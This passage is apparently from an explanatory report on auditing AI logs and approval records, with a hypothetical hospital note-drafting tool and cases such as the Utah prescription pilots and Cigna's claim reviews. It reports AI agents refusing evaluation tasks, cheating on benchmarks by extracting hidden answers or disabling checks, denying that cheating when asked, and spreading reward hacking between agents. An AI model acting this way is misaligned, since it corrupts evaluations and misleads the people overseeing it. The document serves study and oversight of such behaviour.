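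A system's written reasoning is probably most dependable when the task is too hard to do without it, such as a dose calculation with several stages. The system then relies partly on the written steps to reach its result, and an error in the result can often be traced to one of them.

All of this depends on having the original text of the model's reasoning, and several leading providers give customers only a summary. A hospital that uses such a model could save every response it receives and still lack the passage that mentioned the guideline.

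## What can be learned by reading many logs together?

Replaying one visit may explain one missing scan, but the hospital's safety office can't use it to work out how often NoteAssist leaves scans out, or whether the omissions cluster in one clinic or under one template. Someone has to go through hundreds or thousands of drafts and record the same facts about each.

Evaluators, who test AI models, have the most practice at reading many logs together. They usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and call the trace of one attempt a transcript. A transcript can run to dozens of pages, but most benchmark results include only the share of tasks passed.

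### How evaluators read transcripts in bulk

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on current practice. The researchers come from several organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In their worked example, agents had to break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. The models scored lower than expected, and the researchers wanted to know why.

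The researchers first read some transcripts themselves. Estimating a rate requires a random sample, but an evaluator looking for problems does better to pick transcripts that are likely to contain them. A suspiciously short success may involve a shortcut, and a run that hit a limit may have had a broken tool. Here, the low-scoring runs contained refusals, where the agent described a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only some of these, because models worded their refusals in many ways.

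The researchers then wrote a coding scheme, a set of categories defined precisely enough for different readers to apply in the same way. The four categories were no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). A language model read each transcript and assigned a category, citing the relevant messages.

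Finally, they compared the AI reader's labels with a human's on 400 transcripts, and the labels matched 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, the AI reader had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found.

Refusals are fairly easy to identify, though, and one researcher supplied all the human labels. In the comparison, the researchers also found agents that quit after claiming the task was unsolvable. They added these cases to the definition of indirect refusal, then checked the revised reader against the same transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter check, on transcripts that nobody used to refine the scheme.

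Other evaluators add safeguards against mistakes by the AI reader. In the system described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a detection when the average is at least 5. The models also see the task's intended solution, which NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says made them better at recognising shortcuts. AI readers also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. To guard against this, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 800 runs by research agents, required the reader to support every reported problem with a line number, file name or exact figure.

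The safety office could use a similar procedure. It might sample drafts from every clinic, define "missing follow-up" in writing, give an AI reader each draft with the chart and the guideline, and have clinicians independently label a few hundred drafts.

### When transcripts changed the meaning of a score

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent tests across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They had GPT-5 read 2,184 of the transcripts using Docent, a transcript-reading tool from the research organisation Transluce. Of these, 550 came from TAU-bench Airline, a simulated customer-service desk. The benchmark's official code included an agent that learned from sample conversations, and GPT-5's reading revealed that some of these samples came from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with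 this agent and had to discard the results. If they had looked only at the pass rates, they would probably have published inflated scores.

The other 1,634 transcripts came from three benchmarks on web research and scientific computing. In eight cases, an agent doing web research came across the answer in an online copy of the benchmark or in a research paper, though at least two of these agents did not use it. Other agents wrote plausible numbers into their code to pass the tests. Scores could also be too low, because agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many of those tasks the agents would have passed without the obstacle.

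Comparing models on the same task helps show whether a problem comes from the task or the model. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw, for instance to take a server offline. CAISI found that several models succeeded on the same few tasks without exploiting the intended flaw, which suggests that those tasks had loopholes. GPT-4o, for example, flooded a server with random data. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, only o4-mini passed tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. It did so on 5 of 498 tasks, once by disabling the failing check. This looks more like a problem with that model, although CAISI ran each task only once per model.

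Evaluators can find some faults without reading much text. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts, from nine models that each tried 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of an apology and a refusal, most of which it submitted as answers. B4 had therefore not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and its score on those attempts does not show whether it could have succeeded.

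Kirgis and colleagues went back to TAU-bench Airline with a different agent and 13 models, some of them newer. The agents' chance of passing a task five times out of five averaged 20.8%. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially the more capable ones, had AI readers judge whether the "wrong" answers were wrong, and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine conflicted with the airline policy that the agents had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

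The agents averaged 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. Their original average of 20.8% also included an equal number of flawed tasks, so they must have averaged only 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6% on those. Including the flawed tasks had roughly halved the score. The 40.0% may be slightly too high, because the search concentrated on unfairly hard tasks and could have missed some unfairly easy ones.

The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressured the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

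The largest effect on a headline number comes from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

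| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a handful of cheating attempts can change the result a lot.

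Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. This is their reply to people who would defend the last row of the table because a model clever enough to find a loophole has shown ability. Their argument seems right for most purposes. An agent that passes by finding a leaked answer has shown some skill at searching, but it will have no answer file to find when a customer has a real software fault.

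Many attempts to cheat don't affect the score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some cybersecurity runs. AISI counts any action outside a task's scope or rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) says there were five models with 475 runs each, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results, which its staff review by hand. CAISI likewise found that every model it tested on one benchmark had tried guessing flags, always without success. To correct a score, an evaluator should therefore count only the cheating that led to a pass.

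Asking the models would not have produced the same information. When AISI asked about their runs, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

### When most flags are false alarms

People who check an AI reader usually look at what it flagged. Kapoor and colleagues did this for one category on each of three benchmarks, and found that the flags were correct in 87% of 49 cases, 100% of 31 and 94% of 36. For one of those categories, they also found that GPT-5's labels agreed with Claude Sonnet 4's at 0.82 out of 1, corrected for chance. They did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have required people to read long, unflagged transcripts. AISI tested its reader on known examples of cheating, but still treats its figures as lower bounds.

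High percentages like these are easier to reach when the behaviour is common. GPT-5 flagged a broken instruction in 67% of failed web-research runs, for example. For a rare problem, the same reader could be wrong most of the time. Suppose it catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If p is the share of transcripts that are bad, the share of flags that are correct is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

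When half of all transcripts are bad, about 99% of the flags are correct, but when only 0.1% are bad, the share of correct flags falls to about 8%. At that lower rate, 100 of 100,000 NoteAssist drafts would be bad, and the reader would flag 90 of them along with 999 sound ones.

Such a reader is still useful, because clinicians could find 90 bad drafts by checking 1,089 instead of 100,000. But if the hospital counted every flag as an error, it would report an error rate of 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. If a second reader with the same error rates rechecked the flagged drafts, and its mistakes were independent of the first reader's, about 81 bad drafts and 10 sound ones would remain flagged. Two language models may well misread the same passage in the same way, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

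Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that this only moves the problem, since somebody must now evaluate the evaluator. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a task of thousands of steps, and that a close reading of existing runs is often worth more than paying for new ones. Their reply is persuasive for behaviour that is visible in the text, but less so when somebody has tried to hide the problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with extensive logs did little better than chance at recognising sabotaged research.

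### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a clinician reads 300 randomly chosen drafts and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all drafts were bad, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the clinician cannot rule out a rate of up to about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n clean cases. In a hospital that produces 200,000 drafts a year, a rate of 1% would mean 2,000 bad ones.

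Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean drafts. The rule also assumes that the clinician notices every bad draft. If the clinician misses half of them, the limit after 300 drafts doubles to 2%. The sample also has to be random, so 300 drafts from the clinic that volunteered for the review would not support the same conclusion.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so some patterns are visible only when an investigator reads their logs together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Of the agents that used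 the model GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the round before. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Cheating was at 12% in that later round when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

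Someone reading the agents' logs one at a time could count the cheats but not trace how they spread. Tracing the spread requires a record of who wrote each submission, in which round, and which agents then saw it. Even with the logs joined, the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't prove that agents copied each other. Cheating neighbours became more common in later rounds, so anything else that increased cheating over time would also have widened the gap.

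Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only what the agents saw. Adding one cheat, marked as accepted, to a team's shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat themselves. An auditor who looked only at the reviewer's log would think the control had worked almost perfectly.

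It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

The possibility that cheating spreads between agents affects how an auditor should choose transcripts. A random sample of 10% of agents includes both members of only about 1% of neighbouring pairs (0.1 × 0.1), so it misses nearly all the links. To see spread, the auditor has to take whole teams, or start from a known case of cheating and trace which agents saw it. But transcripts from one team are not independent, as the rule of three requires. Three hundred transcripts from a single team may all be clean only because none of its agents happened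 to cheat first.

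## Does a record of who approved a decision show that it was properly assessed?

The committee approved NoteAssist on the condition that clinicians would review every draft. If the safety office finds that a clinician accepted every draft in its sample, the hospital will have met that condition on paper. An approval record shows who accepted, changed or rejected an AI output, and when. It is good evidence that this person gave permission, provided nobody else could use their account, but much weaker evidence that they checked the draft first.

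### What an assessment needs

A hypothetical entry reads "Dr Osei accepted draft 5512 unchanged, 14:32." Dr Osei assessed the draft properly only if several other things were also true, and most of them would have to be checked in other records.

| What a proper assessment needs | What the entry shows | What other records could add |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant information, such as the scan report | Nothing | Which documents Dr Osei opened |
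| Enough time | The moment of acceptance | When the draft appeared, and how many others Dr Osei accepted that hour |
| Competence | A name | Training and specialty |
| Power to refuse | That Dr Osei accepted | Whether clinicians could reject a draft, how often they did, and what happened to them when they did |
| A check against the outcome | Nothing | What follow-up the patient turned out to need |

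Dr Osei could not have known the outcome at 14:32, but the hospital will need it later to find out whether Dr Osei judges such drafts well.

Even with every item in the last column, the office would know only that Dr Osei could have assessed the draft. The chart may have been open for ten minutes while Dr Osei was on the phone. These records are better at showing that an assessment did not happen than that it did, because nobody can check a draft against a scan report they have never seen.

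### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Janssen summarises it as covering the ability to understand the system, intervene and override it. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

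These requirements cover much of the table, but they mostly concern how an organisation designs and staffs its oversight. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A vendor could show that the reject button works, and a hospital could show that Dr Osei took the training course, without either knowing what Dr Osei did with draft 5512.

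Janssen applies his test for factual questions to whether a person was able to intervene, which depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to stop the system when the decision was made. Suppose an agent alerts a supervisor at 10:00:00 and sends a payment at 10:00:02. A log of the payment alone shows that it went through. A log that also includes the alert and the supervisor's permissions shows that the supervisor had two seconds to stop it. Janssen concludes that an organisation can comply with the wording of the logging duty in Article 12 and still have no evidence that effective oversight was possible. His richer record would provide that evidence, but it would not show whether a supervisor who had ten minutes used them to assess the payment.

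For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, and the logs must identify them. Two names are better evidence than one if each person examined the images independently, but the second name adds much less if that person agreed after seeing the first person's verdict.

### Actions without a record of their authorisation

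Some logs do not even establish that anyone gave permission. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical and policy material. For each document, they recorded which controls a reader could clearly make out:

| Control | Documents that clearly showed it |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
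| Traces or other monitoring | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |

Many of the other documents mentioned human review or approval but left out when it happened or what the reviewer saw. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised that recipient or which policy allowed it. If NoteAssist could book appointments as well as suggest them, its log might likewise contain a booking with no link to a clinician's decision.

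The counts do not measure how common these controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in some detail, one person did most of the coding, and an organisation may have controls it does not publish. Still, an outsider can learn far more from such documents about what agents can do than about who permits them to do it.

Shi and DiFranzo also explain that an approval is useful only if it comes before the action, such as a payment, and the person can see what they are approving. For an airline booking, they need to see the exact itinerary, price, travellers and restrictions, which a general "shall I proceed?" may leave out. If the screen shows only the agent's own summary, the reviewer may miss the same facts that the agent missed. An approval record should therefore include a copy of what was on the screen, or at least a fingerprint of it.

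### Why acceptance rates mislead

Organisations with thousands of approval records often reduce them to an acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers let through unchanged. A high rate may mean that the system is accurate, that the reviewers are not paying attention, or some of both. If p is the system's accuracy, then

acceptance rate = p × (share of right outputs accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong outputs accepted)

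Suppose a perfect reviewer checks 1,000 drafts from a system that is 95% accurate, and an inattentive one accepts 95% of everything from a system that is only 80% accurate:

| | Perfect reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 950 of 950 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 0 of 50 | 190 of 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

Both logs contain 950 acceptances and 50 rejections, but the second reviewer, who was inattentive, let 190 errors into patients' records. Rejections don't show that a reviewer was careful either, since 40 of the 50 drafts this reviewer rejected had no errors.

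The acceptance rate is more informative if the hospital knows the system's accuracy from another source. If the system is 80% accurate, 800 of 1,000 drafts are right, so a reviewer who accepted 950 accepted at least 150 wrong ones. When the acceptance rate is higher than the accuracy, the difference is the minimum share of all drafts that were wrong but accepted. An acceptance rate below the accuracy does not show that the reviewer caught the wrong drafts, because a careless reviewer may reject good drafts and accept wrong ones.

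### Seeded errors and known outcomes

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among AI outputs to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If the hospital planted 100 faulty drafts, the perfect reviewer would reject them all and the inattentive one would accept about 95. The hospital also needs some drafts it knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

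With both results, the hospital can rearrange the formula to estimate the system's accuracy. Let A be the acceptance rate, a the share of right drafts accepted and b the share of wrong drafts accepted:

p = (A − b) / (a − b)

If a reviewer accepts 98% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 95% implies that the system's accuracy is 0.65 / 0.68, or about 96%. About 1.4% of the drafts this reviewer accepts would still be wrong. The inattentive reviewer accepts right and wrong drafts at the same rate, so the formula would divide by zero, and that reviewer's acceptance rate contains no information about the system's accuracy.

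The hospital can also estimate b from real errors instead of planted ones. It would take a random sample of old drafts, including accepted ones, and ask clinicians who have not seen the first verdict to work out what follow-up each patient needed. The sample may contain few errors. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. If the original reviewers had caught 12 of those, the 95% interval for their true catch rate would run from about 36% to 81%.

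Seeding gives larger numbers, but it has problems of its own:

- The planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A wrong drug name is visible on the page, whereas a missing scan is noticeable only to somebody who knows that it should be there.
- Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful while it lasts. Keeping it secret avoids this, but staff who find out may feel that the hospital tricked them.
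- Planting many errors makes mistakes more common than usual, and people may look harder when they expect to find something.
- A planted error that a reviewer misses could harm a patient, so the software must withdraw it before anyone acts on it.

If a reviewer catches most of the errors planted to test them, this shows that they can catch that kind of error under the conditions of the test. Missing most of them is stronger evidence that the reviewer checks poorly, especially if the errors were easy to spot.

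Researchers can use the same method more freely, because no patient depends on the result. In the sabotage experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, for example, the researchers knew which research projects contained sabotage and the auditors did not. An approval record from an auditor who had missed the sabotage would have looked like one from an expert who had found nothing wrong.

Shi and DiFranzo cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues that helps explain why reviewers let errors through. People may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Interrupting them helps only if it makes them think about the case, because otherwise they dismiss the interruption out of habit. Before NoteAssist shows its recommended follow-up, a hospital could ask clinicians to write down their own. This would also leave a better record, because the log would contain a judgement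 that the AI could not have influenced. But it would take up some of the time the hospital bought NoteAssist to save.

### Second opinions on AI prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah offers some data on how doctors review AI decisions. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first phase, a licensed doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, doctors will review renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually they will review only a random sample.

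In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked state officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused, arguing in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor reviewed every decision, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". This argument treats approval as proof of assessment. In the same letter, they invited the board to examine how often doctors agreed with the AI, which is an acceptance rate.

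In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

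The 97% figure depends on which cases a second doctor reviewed. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and queried 9. The second doctor approved about 6 of those 9. No second doctor reviewed the 91 approvals, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had reviewed those 91 and queried 5, both doctors would have approved only 86 renewals in 100. Rechecking a random sample of the approvals would have been much more useful for safety, because any harmful renewal the first doctor missed would be among the 91 approvals.

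The disagreements are still evidence that some doctors were not approving everything automatically. They also show how much the decision depends on the reviewer, as the second doctor usually overruled the first one's request for more information. The first doctor may have been too cautious or the second too relaxed, and only the patients' later health could show which.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared two sources of this information in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May. A dispensing record lists the drugs a patient has collected from pharmacies. A full health record may also contain recent blood tests, new diagnoses and notes that a specialist has stopped a drug. A doctor could study a dispensing record carefully and still renew a drug that a blood test would have ruled out. The pilot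 reduces this risk by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Even so, the Office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was on the list of eligible drugs.

The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record and note the reason when a patient declines. Those notes would also improve the approval records, because an investigator could identify the renewals that a doctor approved without the full record.

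The memorandum also contains a fair defence of the pilot. In ordinary primary care, a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to each patient's recent tests or symptoms, so the AI would not always be replacing careful individual review. But this also weakens the officials' reply to the board, because it means a doctor's approval of a refill is often poor evidence of careful review, with or without AI.

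Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the state has since started an independent review. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the known disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had also attacked the AI and its safeguards and found potential weaknesses, but the report does not mention a similar test of the doctors.

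### How timing exposed Cigna's reviews

Records of how long a review took have occasionally been enough to cast serious doubt on it. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software called PXDX to check claims against a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and a company doctor signed off. PXDX was a fairly simple matching tool, but the approval step resembled one for an AI system.

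Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna's records contained a doctor's signature. But internal documents showed that its doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through its PXDX system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

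The evidence came from totals, not from a timestamp on each claim. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared and how fast, and reporters saw a spreadsheet of the totals. One medical director had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim.

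Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It described PXDX as a way to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. A very short review can be reasonable if a decision only requires checking a code against a list. That argument is weaker here because at least one denial letter told the patient his test was not "medically necessary", which is a medical judgement.

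That patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld it, saying he had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna's file would by then have contained two doctors' names in support of a decision that the first independent reviewer rejected.

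The timing is evidence about the quality of the reviews. To find out how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, somebody would have to check a random sample of them against the patients' records. One reversal is not enough to estimate that number, and neither are appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those who do are probably not typical.

ProPublica later reported that a congressional inquiry followed in May 2023. Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain PXDX to regulators. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in California, accusing it of failing to review claims properly. Their complaint relied on the 1.2-second average.

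Other organisations could run the same check on their own logs. A hospital could look for clinicians who accept drafts faster than anyone could read them. It should set the threshold carefully, because a clinician who has just seen the patient may spot an error quickly. The check would stop working if clinicians learned about it and began leaving each draft open for a minute before accepting it.

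### A sign-off for AI-drafted notes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that vendors of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recordings of consultations, build in a mandatory attestation that the doctor has checked the notes. OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the province's medical association, had advised doctors to check them, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had. Evaluators had found errors in test notes from all 20 approved vendors, so there was good reason to want checks.

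Supply Ontario, the agency that runs the procurement, agreed with the recommendation. It promised to work with vendors to determine whether future contracts could include mandatory confirmation, so doctors may not see the change for some time.

If the software tied each sign-off to a secure login, a fixed version of the note and a time, the record would prove that a particular doctor claimed to have reviewed that text. It would also show whether a doctor had been asked for a review and which notes had entered patients' files without one, neither of which is easy to establish at present.

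The sign-off would not prove that the doctor read the note. Doctors who must confirm dozens of notes a day may soon click through automatically, as happens with many other pop-up boxes. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests can lead to fatigue and superficial consent. The auditor recognised this weakness elsewhere when it criticised the agency for relying on vendors' own attestations about security.

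Scribes have an advantage over Cigna's system because the doctor took part in the conversation and can check the draft against their own memory, rather than depending entirely on what the software shows. Memory is probably most useful for catching invented or wrong details, such as a drug the doctor did not prescribe. It is less useful for catching omissions, particularly at the end of a long day.

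Ontario could get much more evidence from the sign-off by combining it with other records. If the software saved the original draft as well as the signed note, an auditor could see what doctors corrected. Where patients have agreed, reviewers could also compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and count the errors that doctors missed. The sign-off would then show the auditor when each doctor declared the note correct.

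### Utah's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health began a different pilot in Utah in the autumn of 2026. Its AI issues first prescriptions as well as refills, though only for adults with acne that is not severe, and only for treatments that patients put on their skin. It chooses from treatment plans that people have approved in advance, using photographs of the face and structured medical data. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review, each of which leaves a different record:

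| Stage | What the record would prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients: a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it | A doctor authorised every prescription in advance | That the doctor studied the photographs or would have caught a mistake |
| Next stage, 500 patients: a doctor reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | A doctor looked back at each case, and when | That a doctor authorised it, or stopped an error in time |
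| After that: a doctor reviews a weekly sample | Which prescriptions the doctor checked and what the doctor found | Anything specific about the rest |

Moving from one stage to the next requires evidence that the AI is safe enough to run with less review. Suppose the doctor checks one prescription for each of the first 100 patients and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 6% if the doctor misses half of all errors. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, those limits would be 0.6% and 1.2%. Without seeded errors or independent rechecks, nobody knows how many errors the doctor misses, so finding none in the first stage could mean that the AI performed well or that the doctor checked too quickly to notice its mistakes.

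Nolla cites as a sign of strong performance an earlier finding that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This figure is also an acceptance rate. It is more persuasive if the clinicians chose a treatment before they saw the AI's suggestion, and less so if they only clicked to agree.

Looser review can still produce good evidence. In the third stage, a doctor with a small random sample might spend ten minutes on each case, which would reveal more about the error rate than hundreds of ten-second approvals. But most patients would get a prescription no doctor had seen. That may be acceptable for mild acne and a short list of creams. It is harder to accept for Doctronic's drugs, some of which treat serious chronic illness, and the American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a doctor's review at the time of the decision.

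A daily or weekly review also comes too early to check most outcomes, because acne treatments usually take weeks to work. The state would need follow-up data from patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors whom the Office has vetted. An auditor could use the data to recheck prescriptions that Nolla's doctor had approved, a step missing from Doctronic's published results.

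The price of the service may also limit how much attention the doctors can give. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it starts at $4.99 a month. That would pay for very little of a doctor's time, so Nolla has a commercial reason to want the later stages.

### Why it still helps to name someone

Approval records also serve purposes that don't depend on proving the approver was careful. People may take more care when their name is on a decision, and a patient who has been harmed needs somebody to hold responsible. Few patients would want hospitals to leave a surgeon's name off an operation note, even though the name doesn't prove the surgeon's skill.

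This is correct but incomplete, and the Cigna case supports it. Van Terheyden could see from the signed letter which doctor had rejected his claim, and reporters could look up the same name in the spreadsheet to see how many claims she had denied. An unsigned letter would have been much harder to connect to that evidence.

Signing a decision seems to make people more careful only when somebody is likely to check it. Cigna's doctors signed their denials, yet the documents suggest that they spent only about a second on each. Few appeals were expected, so a doctor ran little risk of anyone looking closely at a particular case. The threat of blame also can't make people more careful if they lack the time or power to do the job better. If a hospital gives a clinician 200 drafts to approve in an hour, the clinician's name in the log mainly determines who is blamed for mistakes.

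Redress depends on who is legally liable as well as on whose name is in the record. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a source who said Doctronic had acknowledged that it and its doctors were liable for problems caused by the AI. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about what happens when an error injures a patient.

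The same source told Drug Topics that in later phases of the Doctronic pilot the AI will decide alone, while a Doctronic doctor will still appear as the prescriber. This would usefully give patients a person to complain about, but somebody who found the prescription two years later could easily assume that the doctor had reviewed it. Records would prevent that mistake if they had separate fields for the person responsible and the person who reviewed the case, with the reviewer field left blank when nobody reviewed it.

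Nolla's agreement deals with liability more directly. The company's terms may not exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's outputs. This puts the pressure on the organisation that decides how many doctors to employ and how much time each has for a case.

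## Why can a system's behaviour drift without the logs showing it?

The committee approved NoteAssist after reading evaluation reports on how it behaved at the time. If its drafts have become worse since then, the approval record won't show it, and the log entries may not either. An entry from October can contain the usual model name, a normal response time and a clinician's acceptance, just as an entry from April did.

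Drift is hard to find by reading individual log entries because finding it requires comparing many cases with a baseline, a measurement from an earlier period. One October draft that leaves out a scan is an error, but it doesn't establish drift. To find out whether NoteAssist leaves out scans more often than it did in April, the hospital needs the error rate for both months, and logs rarely record which drafts were wrong.

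### What can change

Researchers distinguish changes in a system's inputs (covariate shift) from changes in the link between inputs and correct answers (concept drift). Both can happen while the software stays the same. The supplier can also replace the model, and the supplier or the deployer can change the prompts and infrastructure around it.

| What changes | Example at the hospital | What the log would contain |
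|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A clinic for older patients starts using NoteAssist | Normal entries, with a different mix of patients |
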